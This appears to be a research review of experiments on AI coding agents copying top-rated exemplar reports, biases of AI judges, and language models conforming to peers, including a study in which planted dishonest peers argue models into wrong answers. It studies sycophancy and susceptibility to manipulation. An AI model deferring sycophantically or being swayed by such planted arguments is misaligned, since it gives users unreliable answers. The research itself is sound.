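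Over the whole process, the IQR of the teams' estimates fell by 47%. Menkveld and colleagues describe the decline as fairly even across the stages, but their regression results allow a closer look. They estimated how far the 25th and 75th percentiles moved at each step, using the IQR of the first stage as the unit. The range shrinks when the lower percentile rises or the upper one falls:

change in IQR = change in 75th percentile − change in 25th percentile

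| Step | 25th percentile | 75th percentile | IQR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reviews | +0.07 | −0.06 | −0.13 |
| Five best papers | +0.15 | −0.09 | −0.24 |
| Free final revision | +0.06 | −0.04 | −0.10 |
| All steps together | +0.28 | −0.19 | −0.47 |

Seeing the best papers accounts for 0.24 of the total narrowing of 0.47, or about half. People may thus resemble the agents in responding more to finished examples than to criticism, but the evidence is weak because neither percentile moved by a statistically significant amount at that step. Only the decline over all four stages is well established.

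Written reviews had more effect on the teams' extreme estimates. The distance between the 10th and 90th percentiles fell by 68% over the four stages, and more than half of that decline seems to have come after the reviews, though this split is also uncertain. Some of the teams' first estimates were very strange. One team reported that market efficiency had changed by +74,491% a year, which a reviewer can hardly miss. The agents disagreed mainly over which defensible measure to use, such as dollars or shares, and pointing out an error does not settle that. Reviews may also have corrected some agents' extreme estimates without this showing in Gao and Xiao's comparison of the rounds, which uses the interquartile range and so ignores the highest and lowest quarters of the estimates.

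Gao and Xiao compare the human figure of 47% with their own 80–99% but warn that the comparison is only suggestive. The studies share only one question, and the human teams analysed futures traded on a single exchange, whereas SPY trades on more than 16 venues. The human teams also had an extra stage when they could change their estimates without new code. Menkveld and colleagues allowed teams to update their results, whereas Gao and Xiao asked their agents for a revised version. An agent may change something simply because a change seems to be expected.

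The biggest mismatch between the two figures is that the 47% covers all six of the human study's hypotheses, but the 80–99% covers only those of the agents' results that converged. Across all six of the agents' hypotheses, the percentage changes in the pooled range average out to a fall of about 1.5%. The large rise for market efficiency heavily affects that figure, so it may be fairer to average the ranges themselves. Their average fell 24%, from 4.95 points to 3.74. By either calculation, the agents converged less than the human teams did.

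## Did the agents adopt better methods or only copy them?

Gao and Xiao think the agents only copied. They call the switches between dollar and share volume economically irrational and describe them as "imitation without understanding". In their view, an agent that had counted dollars to track flows of money had no analytical reason to count shares just because a top-rated report did. In their follow-up paper, they are a little more careful and suggest that the agents reached "agreement on whom to copy rather than on what is correct". In both papers, they link this to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to adopt a user's stated opinion even when it is wrong.

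The evidence is the pattern of the agents' switches, not any reasons they gave. This pattern is most striking for volume, and it is odder than simple copying.

### How the two camps changed places

Two of the five exemplars counted shares, two counted dollars, and one counted the number of trades. Of the 90 agents that started out counting dollars, 78 ended up counting shares, and of the 60 that started out counting shares, 41 ended up counting dollars. Another 17 agents ended up counting trades, which no agent had done in the first round. Only 14 of the 150 finished with the measure they started with.

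Gao and Xiao call this a near-random shuffle. If each agent had picked one of the five exemplars at random and copied its measure, two fifths of the 90 dollar agents, or 36, would have picked a dollar report and kept their measure. Likewise, 24 of the 60 share agents would have kept theirs. The table compares these expected numbers, which are not Gao and Xiao's, with the actual results.

| Starting measure | | Ended with dollars | Ended with shares | Ended with trades |
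|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars (90 agents) | Random copying | 36 | 36 | 18 |
| | Observed | 4 | 78 | 8 |
| Shares (60 agents) | Random copying | 24 | 24 | 12 |
| | Observed | 41 | 10 | 9 |

If the agents had copied at random, about 60 of them, give or take a dozen, would have ended with the measure they started with, and an agent's first measure would not have helped predict its last. Instead, predicting that every agent would end with whichever of the two main measures it had not started with is correct for 119 of the 150.

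Agents abandoned their own methods far more often than they would have if they were copying blindly. This suggests that they took the exemplars as a request to change, and the prompt did ask each agent for a revised version.

The request can't be the whole explanation, because it covered all six questions and agents kept their measures on some of them. On price impact, four of the five exemplars measured price moves around individual trades, and the fifth used the Amihud ratio. All 84 agents that already measured price moves around individual trades kept doing so. If each had copied an exemplar at random, about 17 would have switched to the Amihud ratio.

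The results on both questions fit a rule in which an agent keeps its measure if most of the exemplars use it, and otherwise switches to the most common alternative. On volume, two of the five exemplars counted dollars and two counted shares, so neither measure had a majority. Under this rule, agents that counted dollars would switch to shares and those that counted shares would switch to dollars, which is roughly what happened. But the rule is a guess made to fit the counts, and Gao and Xiao did not test it.

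The counts also don't show when agents switched. They compare the first round with the last, a span of two revisions, and some agents may have switched after the written reviews, before they saw any exemplar. An agent that went from dollars to shares in one revision and back in the next would count as having kept its measure, so nearly all of the 119 agents counted as switching must have switched in only one revision.

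This affects the explanation for the switching but not the prediction for random copying, since an agent that copies a random exemplar adopts that exemplar's measure whatever it used before. If most of the switching came after the reviews, the exemplars caused little of it, and the agents were responding to criticism or just to being asked for a revision. Gao and Xiao have made the agents' results and code public, so anyone could count the switches in each round.

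### When switching is reasonable

The switches were irrational only if the agents had good reasons for their first choice, and many may not have. The Sonnet agents split evenly between dollars and shares, as one would expect if each had chosen at random. An agent with no reason to prefer counting dollars loses nothing by counting shares, and it makes no error because both measures are valid. Gao and Xiao say that the final estimates are no more correct than the first ones.

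The task format left little room for a better response. The instructions specified a results file with exactly six rows, one for each question. An agent that learned from the exemplars that volume has two meanings could discuss both in its report, but it could enter only one in the file.

Deference to other analysts can be reasonable too. Suppose that one of two methods suits a question better, and that every analyst, the agent included, picks the better one 60% of the time, independently of the rest. Each analyst who chooses a method then multiplies the odds in its favour by 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5. An agent that used the Amihud ratio for price impact saw four exemplars against its method and one for it. With its own choice included, the count is four to two:

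odds that the other method is better = 1.5⁴ ÷ 1.5² = 2.25, a probability of about 69%

So the agent should switch on price impact, although the four exemplars come from two closely related models and should count for less than four independent ones would. On volume, by the same reasoning, the agent should stay with its own choice, because the two dollar reports and the two share reports cancel out and only that choice is left to decide between them. Deference can therefore justify what the agents did on price impact but not what they did on volume.

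Even on price impact, the switch had a drawback. The 58 agents that gave up the Amihud ratio moved to measuring how far prices move around individual trades. Unlike the Amihud ratio, this requires working out whether the buyer or the seller started each trade. Gao and Xiao point out that a standard test for this performs poorly on a fund like SPY, where trades can follow one another within a millisecond and the spread is often one cent, and that no agent checked its accuracy.

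Other practices the agents copied may well have been improvements. Market data from neighbouring days tend to be correlated, and a standard error that ignores this is usually too small. In the first round, 9% of agents made no correction to their standard errors. Any of these agents that copied a correction from an exemplar improved its report, whichever measure of volume it used.

The dummy variables for 2020 and 2022, which nearly every agent adopted in its volatility analysis, are harder to judge. They help when studying ordinary years, but they remove relevant variation when studying whether volatility changed over the whole decade.

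### What "better" means when several methods are valid

There is no true trend in "trading volume" to check the agents' results against, so the merit of their methods has to be judged another way. In their follow-up paper, Gao and Xiao have an AI agent grade analytical choices by three conditions taken from the behavioural scientist Uri Simonsohn and his colleagues. A choice must estimate the quantity that the claim is about, use an estimator and statistical test that suit the study's design, and differ from the other choices in more than name.

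They applied these conditions to ten published studies rather than to the 150 agents' reports. The grader rated 952 of 1,857 options valid, 624 questionable and 281 invalid. In three of the studies, the invalid options included the one used for the headline result.

Merit in this sense means meeting a minimum standard, and the grades do not rank the methods that meet it. Dollar volume and share volume would presumably both qualify as measures of trading volume, so switching between them does not change merit. Switching from an uncorrected standard error to a corrected one does add merit.

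The threshold also depends on which model applies it. When Gao and Xiao repeated the whole procedure with a model from OpenAI, its grades agreed with the original grades on 221 (66%) of the 334 options they could match.

An agent can adopt a better method without understanding why it is better, merely because the report that used it had a high rating. Several missing controls would help separate understanding from copying. Giving agents five random reports, or five low-rated ones, would show whether the quality of the reports made any difference. Giving them the top five without the ratings would show how much the ratings mattered.

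The experiment's logs contain the messages that agents wrote as they worked, so a researcher could also look for the agents' reasons by searching for passages in which an agent weighs dollars against shares. A stated reason may not be the real cause of a choice. But if no agent mentions the difference between the measures, it would be hard to argue that the agents weighed it.

### Who chose the exemplars

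Gao and Xiao warn that the Sonnet and Opus reviewers whose scores were used to choose the exemplars may have preferred certain methods. For instance, an Opus reviewer might favour the variance ratio because every Opus agent used it. Agreement among the agents would then partly reflect the reviewers' preferences. Gao and Xiao did not formally test for this.

Their ratings contain some evidence of it, though. Gao and Xiao divided the reports into thirds by the reviewers' score for the volume answer. In the lowest third, the estimates had an interquartile range of 10.60 points, so both measures must have been common there. In the highest third, the range was only 0.82 points. Gao and Xiao explain that the reviewers gave better scores to reports that counted dollars, the more common measure. On price impact, the high-rated reports also used the more common measure more often than the rest.

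In Menkveld and colleagues' study, by contrast, human teams with higher ratings disagreed less with one another on all six questions. Gao and Xiao attribute this to differences in competence that the human reviewers could detect. They think the AI reviewers' scores mostly reflected a preference for certain measures.

The ranking depended on the whole report, so a report could rank highly for its analysis of spreads and volatility. This could explain why only two of the five exemplars used dollar volume, even if the reviewers liked that measure. The agents that read an exemplar learned only that it had scored well overall.

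The exemplars were also revised reports, but the scoring that Gao and Xiao describe in detail took place before the revision. One exemplar counted trades, which no agent had done in the first round. The agent that wrote it must therefore have adopted this measure while revising, possibly after the reviewers had scored the reports. If so, the agents that took up the measure copied a choice that no reviewer had rated.

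### Do AI judges share a taste?

Research on AI judges suggests that these reviewers could well have had preferences unrelated to merit. In *AI AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) gave language models two descriptions of the same product, one from a human seller and one by GPT-4, and asked which to buy. Seven of the eight models chose GPT-4's version between 83% and 95% of the time, while human assistants preferred it 28% of the time.

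Seven of the eight models chose GPT-4's versions of scientific abstracts 70% to 82% of the time, but the human assistants also preferred them, choosing them 60% of the time. GPT-4 may have written better abstracts, so Laurito and colleagues call this result inconclusive.

All 150 reports in Gao and Xiao's experiment came from AI agents, so a preference for AI text over human text could not have changed their ranking, though a preference for some AI styles over others could have. The models that strongly preferred GPT-4's product descriptions chose GPT-3.5's less often, 62% to 79% of the time.

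*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) examines whether each model prefers its own prose or models prefer the same prose. It reanalyses a larger version of the experiment, published in 2025, in which each of five models judged texts by all five. Once the analysis accounted for how much each writer's text appealed to every judge and how much each judge favoured AI text in general, models chose their own text only 1.9 percentage points more often (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6), so the effect may be zero. By contrast, every judge chose GPT-4's product descriptions at least 77% of the time. These judges were much older models than Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, whose tastes may differ.

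Other studies do find that judges favour their own work. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares how medical AI judges rank their own answers with how outside judges rank the same answers, so that preferring an answer because it is better doesn't count as bias. Every judge ranked its own answers more favourably than the outside judges did. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias.

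*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reaches a different result with material that carries no writing style. Ten models judged selections from a shared list of story constraints. When they weren't told who had made each selection, the preference for their own disappeared. When selections were labelled, judges gave higher scores to those labelled as their own and lower scores to those labelled as another's, regardless of who had made them. The two findings are compatible if judges respond to a familiar style without recognising their own work.

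Judges' preferences for other models in their own family seem less consistent. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), two of three judges favoured smaller models from their own family slightly more than the other judges did, by 3.8% and 2.6%, while the third favoured its own family 2.8% less. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), a study of image captions, finds a preference for related models in nine of 12 pairings within the Qwen family.

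A preference shared by both reviewers is a bigger concern for Gao and Xiao's ranking than each reviewer's favouritism towards its own model. Each report had one reviewer of each kind, so if reviewers added one point to every report from their own model, every report would gain one point and the order would not change. A shared preference, whether for dollar volume or for a certain style of prose, would not cancel out in this way.

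Reviewers from other companies would make it easier to spot preferences peculiar to Anthropic's models. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) uses panels in which no judge scores its own output to separate family preference from the quality of the answers. But if models from different companies share a preference, as Żatuchin's results suggest, a mixed panel would have it too.

### How good are the top five likely to be?

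Even unbiased reviewers make mistakes, so when someone picks the top few from a large group, some will have been picked because reviewers overrated them.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that scores and merit both follow a bell curve, and measure both in standard deviations from the average. The five highest scores out of 150 then average about 2.2. The expected merit of those five reports is lower, because scores track merit imperfectly:

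expected merit = correlation between score and merit × 2.2

With a correlation of 0.3, the expected merit is 0.66, which about a quarter of all agents exceed. Each of the five has about a one in four chance of being worse than the average report, and there is a 75% chance that at least one is. With a correlation of 0.7, the expected merit rises to about 1.5, which only about 6% of agents exceed.

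The 0.3 figure is an illustration. Gao and Xiao had no independent measure of merit to compare the scores with, so the real correlation could be higher or lower.

The exemplars are still better than average in this example, so a typical agent gains by copying them. If every agent ended up with the exemplars' expected merit, the average would rise from 0 to 0.66, but the best quarter of agents would get worse.

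### A simulated community that copies success

Louis and Dubova (2026), in *Nothing Deceives Like Success*, found much the same trade-off in a computer model of a scientific community. The scientists in their model are small neural networks, far simpler than language models.

Each run creates an artificial world with three to eight variables, which follow regular patterns in some regions and are only noise elsewhere. Between 20 and 200 simulated scientists make a total of 2,500 measurements over 300 rounds. Each scientist's theory is a network with three to eight hidden units that the scientist trains to reproduce the data.

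A scientist judges theories by how well they fit data that the community has already collected, which Louis and Dubova call perceived success. They also compute actual success, which the scientists never see. It measures how well a theory predicts new data points from the part of the world that the scientist's community studies.

Scientists whose theories seem poor are the most likely to copy. If one leaves out their preference for members of their own community, the chance that they copy scientist *i* follows this rule:

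P(copy *i*) is proportional to exp(*q*ᵢ ÷ *T*)

Here *q*ᵢ is the gap between the largest error in the community and scientist *i*'s error, and *T* sets how strongly apparent success matters. If three scientists have errors of 10, 12 and 14, their *q* values are 4, 2 and 0. With *T* = 1, their chances of being the model for others are 87%, 12% and just under 2%. With *T* = 10, the chances are 40%, 33% and 27%, which is close to random.

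The copier then copies some of the other network's hidden units, and copies more of them if the other theory seems better. Louis and Dubova compare this to borrowing a single equation from a colleague's model. Gao and Xiao's agents also copied in parts, as with the year dummies.

Louis and Dubova ran the model 2,301 times with randomly drawn settings. The scientists overrated their theories even when they learned nothing from one another, and the gap between perceived and actual success widened as the world became more complex. A stronger preference for successful theories went with slightly higher perceived success (a correlation of 0.17) and very slightly lower actual success (−0.05). The averages hide larger effects on the best and worst theories:

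| Median error (lower is better) | No preference for success | Strong preference for success |
|---|---|---|
| Worst quarter of theories | 168.0 | 114.3 |
| Best quarter of theories | 67.7 | 87.5 |

Copying apparently successful theories improved the worst theories but made the best ones worse. Louis and Dubova give two main reasons. First, communities lost variety, which left fewer different ideas for building a better theory. The median distance between scientists' predictions within a community was 5.45 when scientists strongly preferred to copy success and 20.74 when that preference was weak. Second, some theories looked successful because they had memorised noise in the data. Larger networks can memorise more, and with the largest ones, the most copied scientists were no better than expected by chance.

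Louis and Dubova then used an optimisation program to search for the social settings that produce the highest perceived success. In all six worlds they tried, the search ended at a strong preference for success and the largest networks. Compared with randomly drawn settings, the final settings ranked at the 81st percentile for perceived success but at the 32nd for actual success.

The model is limited because every scientist in a run has the same preference for success, and a community that mixed strategies might do better. The scientists also hold only one theory at a time and can only fit statistical patterns, whereas a coding agent can read an argument for a method and check whether it holds. Louis and Dubova say their results may apply little to real science, where nobody knows precisely how the world is structured or how capable scientists are of building theories.

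The simulated scientists in the model can copy repeatedly over 300 rounds, and the loss of variety can build up. The coding agents in Gao and Xiao's experiment saw exemplars only once. Researchers also can't tell from the agents' reports whether the best work got worse, because nobody can say which reports were best on a question like trading volume. Testing this would require tasks on which researchers can score merit without relying on reviewers.

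## When a right answer exists, do agents follow the peers who have it?

Quiz questions are the simplest tasks with a right answer. In a typical experiment, a model answers a multiple-choice question alone, sees what several peers answered, and answers again. Models follow peers who are right, but they also follow peers who are wrong, sometimes just as readily. How much the exchange helps therefore depends on how often the peers are right and how accurate the model was on its own.

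### Easier to mislead than to correct

*Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) introduced BenchForm, an early benchmark that separately measured how models respond to right and wrong answers from peers. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) directly compared how strongly right and wrong peer answers affect models. The study gave four small open models 2,500 questions on logic, facts and common sense. Each model gave a first answer, read one-line answers from six invented peers, and then gave a final answer.

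In the mixed condition, three peers chose the right answer and the other three each chose a different wrong one. In the other two conditions, all six agreed, either on the right answer or on the same wrong one.

| Peers | Right answers the models lost | Wrong answers the models corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 15.6% | 32.7% |
| All wrong | 62.9% | – |
| All right | – | 51.5% |

Compared with mixed peers, unanimous wrong peers raised the rate at which models abandoned right answers by 47 percentage points, while unanimous right peers raised the rate at which models corrected wrong answers by only 19. Qu and colleagues suggest that peers' answers, given without reasons, may be enough to make a model doubt itself but not enough to help it solve a problem. They also suggest that the questions a model first got wrong were probably harder. If so, the two increases aren't quite comparable.

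Each model saw peer answers that were better and worse than its own, which helps to separate judging from copying. When the peers agreed, none of the four models both corrected many of its errors and kept most of its right answers. Qwen2.5-7B corrected 98.2% of its errors when all the peers were right and gave up 95.5% of its right answers when all were wrong, so it mostly followed its peers. Gemma-2-9B seldom changed its answers, correcting 5.0% of its errors and giving up 18.4% of its right answers. Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B fell between these two, and both gave up right answers at a higher rate than they corrected wrong ones.

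The peers give no reasons, so a model that can't solve the question and reads only "I go with (B)" can judge the answers only by the number of votes.

### When does revising pay?

Three numbers settle whether an agent gains by revising. Let *a* be the share of questions it gets right alone, *h* the share of those right answers that it then loses, and *b* the share of its wrong answers that it corrects. Revision raises accuracy only if

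*b* × (1 − *a*) > *h* × *a*

An agent with *a* = 0.7 gets 70 of 100 questions right and 30 wrong. If it loses 10% of its right answers, or seven, it must correct more than seven of its 30 errors (23.3%) to improve its score. In general, this agent must correct errors at more than 0.7 ÷ 0.3 = 2.33 times the rate at which it loses right answers. For an agent that starts at 90%, the ratio is nine, because it has 90 right answers to lose and only 10 errors to correct.

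Solving for *a* gives the starting accuracy below which revision helps:

*a* < *b* ÷ (*b* + *h*)

The last column of the next table applies this formula to the rates that Qu and colleagues report for mixed peers.

| Model | Right answers lost (*h*) | Wrong answers corrected (*b*) | Revision helps below a starting accuracy of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1% | 55.6% | 93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.8% | 44.0% | 71% |
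| Mistral-7B | 51.7% | 24.4% | 32% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 10.5% | 3.2% | 23% |
| All four | 15.6% | 32.7% | 68% |

At the average rates, an agent that starts with 70% accuracy loses 10.9 right answers in 100 questions and corrects 9.8 wrong ones, so its accuracy falls to 68.9%. The right answer always had three votes and each wrong answer only one, so an agent that conformed to the most popular answer every time would have scored 100%.

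Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy did rise a lot with mixed peers, from roughly 53% to 77% by estimate. The starting accuracy can be estimated from the condition in which all the peers were right, where the model corrected 98.2% of its errors and changed 46.0% of all its answers. If it hardly ever abandoned a right answer in that condition, about 47% of its first answers were wrong. With mixed peers, it would then have corrected about 26 answers in 100 and changed about two from right to wrong.

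The unanimous conditions can be combined in a similar way. Suppose six peers always agree, and their chance of being right doesn't depend on whether the agent is right. With the average rates above, an agent that starts at 70% accuracy gains only if the peers are right at least 74% of the time. If the peers run on the agent's own model, shared errors shrink both the gains and the losses.

*LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure* (Song, Pala and colleagues, 2025) derives the same rule and finds that models usually fail to follow it. Its benchmark, KAIROS, simulates a quiz contest with 3,000 questions on reasoning, knowledge, common sense and creativity. It records what a model answers alone, then creates peers whose answers depend on that answer. Some peers repeat the model's answer. Others pick the wrong option that the model finds most plausible. The rest give the right answer if the model was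 wrong, and an implausible wrong answer if it was right.

Song and colleagues tested five Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The models abandoned right answers at a higher rate than they corrected wrong ones. By the rule above, this lowers the accuracy of any model that starts with more than half its answers right.

In KAIROS, Qwen2.5-14B corrected 72.5% of its errors when peers with a perfect record of agreement gave it the right answer, but 2.9% when they repeated its own wrong answer. A benchmark whose peers were right more often would show a better average, so the overall loss depends as much on the invented peers as on the models.

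KAIROS also varies how much reason a model has to trust its peers by showing it earlier rounds of the contest. Trust depends on how often the peers agreed with the model in those rounds, whether or not either was right. As trust rose from zero to 100%, peers had more influence on Qwen2.5-14B both when they were right and when they were wrong. The model kept 54.0% of its right answers when peers offered a plausible wrong one, down from 67.5%, and corrected 72.5% of its errors when they offered the right one, up from 67.1%.

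### Numbers, expertise and length

Peers can also give reasons, as the exemplars in Gao and Xiao's experiment did. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) had one agent make a final decision after reading an answer and a written argument from each of five peers. The researchers secretly told between zero and five of the peers to argue for a particular wrong answer. The questions covered academic subjects, social bias and the choice of software tools, and the deciding agents ran on Qwen2.5, Gemma3, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini or Claude 3.5 Haiku.

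When all five peers were honest, accuracy generally held steady or rose slightly. Most models also stayed accurate when one or two peers were dishonest, but their accuracy collapsed once three of the five argued for the wrong answer. When all five did, Gemma3 12B scored below 10%.

This may be rational, because the deciding agent had no warning that some peers were dishonest. Experiments with planted majorities measure how badly an agent does when its peers mislead it, but they don't measure how often peers do this in practice.

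The quality of the argument also mattered. When Ko and colleagues replaced the dishonest peers with larger or smaller models, without giving them titles or credentials, arguments from more capable models misled agents more. However, Qwen2.5 14B misled Qwen agents more than GPT-4o did on several tasks. Ko and colleagues suggest that agents find an argument more persuasive when its style is similar to their own, which recalls the shared tastes of AI judges.

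A single dishonest peer usually did little harm with a one-sentence argument but more with a three-paragraph one. On the questions about social bias, the longer argument lowered Qwen2.5 7B's score by about 3 to 4 percentage points. Qwen2.5 14B's score fell by about 10 points on questions that contained the facts needed to answer them but hardly changed on those that did not. An exemplar is usually a long, competent piece of writing by a closely related model, so all of these results suggest that it would be persuasive even when its method is wrong.

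### Who the peers are

*LLMs Trust Their Own* isolates the effect of a peer's identity. Each of 12 open models saw seven peers give the same wrong answer to each question. The questions ranged from Asch's line-comparison task, described in text, to science and logic. The experimenters sometimes told the model it belonged to a group and labelled the peers as members of that group or another.

Without labels, the models conformed on 13.3% of trials. They conformed on 16.7% when the peers were from their own group and 7.6% when the peers were from another. Even when the groups were meaningless, a model assigned to "Group Blue" followed a wrong majority from "Group Green" only 4.2% of the time. People react more strongly to group membership. In a 1990 experiment that the paper used as its template, conformity was 32% without groups, 58% when the peers were from the subject's own group and 8%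 when they were from another.

Human peers were an exception. The models followed a wrong majority of humans 11.8% of the time, which was not significantly less often than they followed an unlabelled majority. This may be because training rewards models for deferring to people. The models may also have assumed that unlabelled participants were human.

Asch's subjects erred far less when one other person gave the right answer. A truthful peer from the same group as the majority did not help the models in this way. When the majority came from the model's own group and the truthful peer came from the other group, conformity even rose to 21.4%, so hearing the right answer from the other group seems to have made the model side more with its own.

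Conformity also depended on labels of merit. It rose from 13.3% to 19.6% when the experimenters described the wrong majority as "safety-aligned", and fell to 6.2% when they described the majority as lacking this credential. The label had no bearing on who could solve the question. Unlike this label, a high rating on a report is related to the report's quality, but these results make it plausible that agents would respond to a rating even if it were uninformative.

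The baseline of 13.3% is far below the 62.9% in Qu and colleagues' experiment, although both used unanimous wrong peers. The models, questions and prompts differed, and the models in Qu and colleagues' experiment had committed to an answer before the peers appeared. Language models have no single rate of conformity, so comparisons are safest within one experiment.

### Many changes need no peers

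Some of what looks like deference to peers may be a response to any answer that appears in the prompt. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) inserted a wrong answer into the prompt, either as plain text or as the statement of a named speaker. A single insertion changed the model's answer 91.6% of the time as plain text and 51.3% of the time when attributed to a speaker. The gap narrowed to 74.7% for six repetitions of the plain text and 62.7% for six different speakers. Models that switched were confident, giving their new wrong answers an average probability of 0.92.

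Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, measured how often agents change their answers without any new text from peers. Five agents running on GPT-4o independently answered 4,900 difficult academic questions. On 1,040 of the questions where they disagreed, each agent answered again under three conditions, starting each time from the same first answer. It only reconsidered in the first condition, also saw the other agents' answers in the second, and saw both their answers and their reasoning in the third. The peers were real agents that had tried to answer correctly.

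The agents changed 37% of their answers when they reconsidered alone. They changed 47% after seeing their peers' answers and 51% after seeing the reasoning. More than half of the changes after seeing peers' answers came from agents that also changed when they reconsidered alone.

To isolate the influence of peers, Hao and colleagues looked only at cases in which the agent kept its answer when reconsidering alone:

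strict conformity rate = (cases in which the agent then adopted a peer's answer) ÷ (cases in which it kept its answer alone)

Agents adopted a peer's answer in 960 of 3,277 cases (29.3%). Of these adoptions, 349 corrected an error, 295 replaced a right answer with a wrong one, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another.

Agents started with the right answer in 1,466 of the 3,277 cases, or 45%. After revision, they had lost 20.1% of those right answers and corrected 19.3% of the 1,811 wrong ones, for a small net gain of 54 right answers. By the break-even rule, revision at these rates helps agents that start below 49% accuracy, as these did. An agent that started at 70% would lose about eight percentage points at the same rates, but it would probably have better peers, so the rates might differ.

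Reasons did not reliably help agents choose well. In 487 cases, an agent that had resisted its peers' bare answers adopted one after reading the reasoning. It corrected an error in 146 of these cases and lost a right answer in 166. Full reasoning still gave the highest individual accuracy on the disputed questions:

| Condition | Individual accuracy, disputed questions | Majority vote, all questions |
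|---|---|---|
| First answers | 36.9% | 76.2% |
| Reconsidering alone | 42.2% | 77.4% |
| Seeing peers' answers | 44.5% | 77.2% |
| Seeing peers' reasoning | 45.9% | 77.4% |

More than half of the individual improvement came from agents reconsidering alone, without any peers. Exchanging reasoning made the group's majority vote no more accurate than reconsidering alone did, since it made 107 group answers right and another 107 wrong, and it used 57% more text. A vote already pools what the agents know, so individual agents can improve by moving towards the majority without changing the group's answer.

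The wording of the request also matters. On another set of questions, Hao and colleagues found that agents changed 8.8% of their answers when told only to answer again, and 16.7% when told to reconsider. This makes it more likely that the request for a revised report caused some of the switches in Gao and Xiao's experiment, though choosing a measure of trading volume is very different from answering a quiz question.

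### Do these findings cover current models?

Most of the models in these experiments are small, old or both. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and the Qwen2.5 models all date from 2024. Newer models may be less easily swayed by their peers, but there is little evidence on them.

Hao and colleagues repeated parts of their experiment with two newer models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-Plus. Both adopted peers' answers, but Qwen3-Plus also changed 74% of its answers to the academic questions when reconsidering alone, compared with 12% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Across all eight combinations of model and question set tested, peer influence corrected at least as many answers as it spoiled, but only the main GPT-4o experiment was large enough to make the difference clear.

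*A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that all the frontier models it tested conformed, mainly when the peers' answer was close to their own and hardly at all when it was far from it. Ten peers were often no more persuasive than five. If this holds generally, an agent would resist an absurd method but adopt one slightly different from its own, which is roughly the choice it faces when shown an exemplar.

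Some recent models seem to tell good challenges from bad ones. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) challenged models' answers with statements of doubt or disagreement rather than with answers from peers. When the challenger sounded fairly confident, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash gave up wrong answers more readily than right ones, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did the reverse. When the challenger simply expressed doubt, Haiku instead gave up wrong answers more readily, so the wording of a challenge can decide whether it helps.

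Explicit reasoning appears to help models resist wrong peers, though not always. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, asking models to reason step by step cut conformity to an unlabelled wrong majority from 13.3% to 6.7% and removed most of the effects of group labels. But Ko and colleagues found that a reasoning model in the deciding role was about as susceptible to dishonest peers as other models.

### When agents can see one another's scores

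In many real tasks, unlike on a quiz, agents can see how well a peer's attempt worked, for example from a program's running time or a test result. That should make copying much safer, since an agent can check whether a peer did better before following it.

*Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (He, Kuhlman and Deng, 2026) tests this with a search game that Winter Mason and Duncan Watts designed for people. Sixteen players search a grid of 101 by 101 cells for 15 rounds. Every cell has a hidden payoff between 0 and 100, and exactly one peak reaches 100. In each round, all the players choose a cell at the same time and learn its payoff. Each player also sees every earlier choice and payoff of the same three neighbours. The aim is to collect as much as possible over the game, so players have to balance searching for a better cell against returning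 to a good one.

He and colleagues put language-model agents running on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, into this game. They compared them with two search rules that use a statistical model to predict the payoff of untried cells from all the payoffs a player has seen, including its neighbours'. One rule picks the cell with the largest expected improvement on the best payoff so far. The other adds a bonus for uncertainty:

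value of a cell = predicted payoff + *κ* × uncertainty

With *κ* = 2, a cell with a predicted payoff of 80 and an uncertainty of 2 has a value of 84, and a cell with a predicted payoff of 70 and an uncertainty of 10 has a value of 90. The rule selects the second cell because it could turn out much better.

Each kind of player played 480 games, on 60 landscapes and eight networks. He and colleagues compared these games with data from 29 sessions of the original experiment, in which people played on the same networks but on different landscapes. The researchers counted a choice as copying if it fell within three cells of a neighbour's previous choice.

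| Players | Copying rate | Correlation of copying with payoff | Average payoff, last round | Games in which the group found 99 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, default | 77% | 0.25 | 84–91 | 25–54% |
| Language model, random start | 86% | 0.42 | 93–97 | 62–76% |
| Two search rules | 74–75% | 0.87–0.90 | 97–100 | 91–99% |
| People | 54% | 0.69 | – | – |

The ranges for payoffs and discoveries cover three levels of difficulty. Players that chose cells at random averaged only 39 to 47 in the last round, so the language-model agents learned something from the payoffs.

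Among individual players following the search rules, those that copied more also earned much more, but this correlation was weak among the default language-model agents. He and colleagues conclude that the language-model agents largely copied their neighbours' positions rather than their success.

The measure is crude because it counts an agent that stays where it is as copying if a neighbour was nearby in the round before. Any group that gathers in one place will therefore show a high rate of copying. Under the search rules, a player that finds the peak stays there for the rest of the game and scores 100 every round. Once its neighbours arrive, it counts as copying even though it is only staying put, and this raises the correlation. The weak correlation for language models is still a warning sign, but a better test would check whether an agent moved towards its best-scoring neighbour more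 often than towards the others.

### A poor start spoiled the sharing

The default agents had a more basic problem. They chose the exact centre of the grid in 7,677 of 7,680 first moves, so all 16 agents learned the payoff of the same cell and had nothing new to tell their neighbours.

Players who all start on the same cell are less likely to find a high-scoring one in the first round. On the hardest landscapes, about 5% of cells yield 80 or more. If sixteen players start at random, the chance that at least one lands on such a cell in the first round is 1 − 0.95¹⁶ = 56%. If they all choose the same cell, the chance is only about 5%, assuming that cell is typical.

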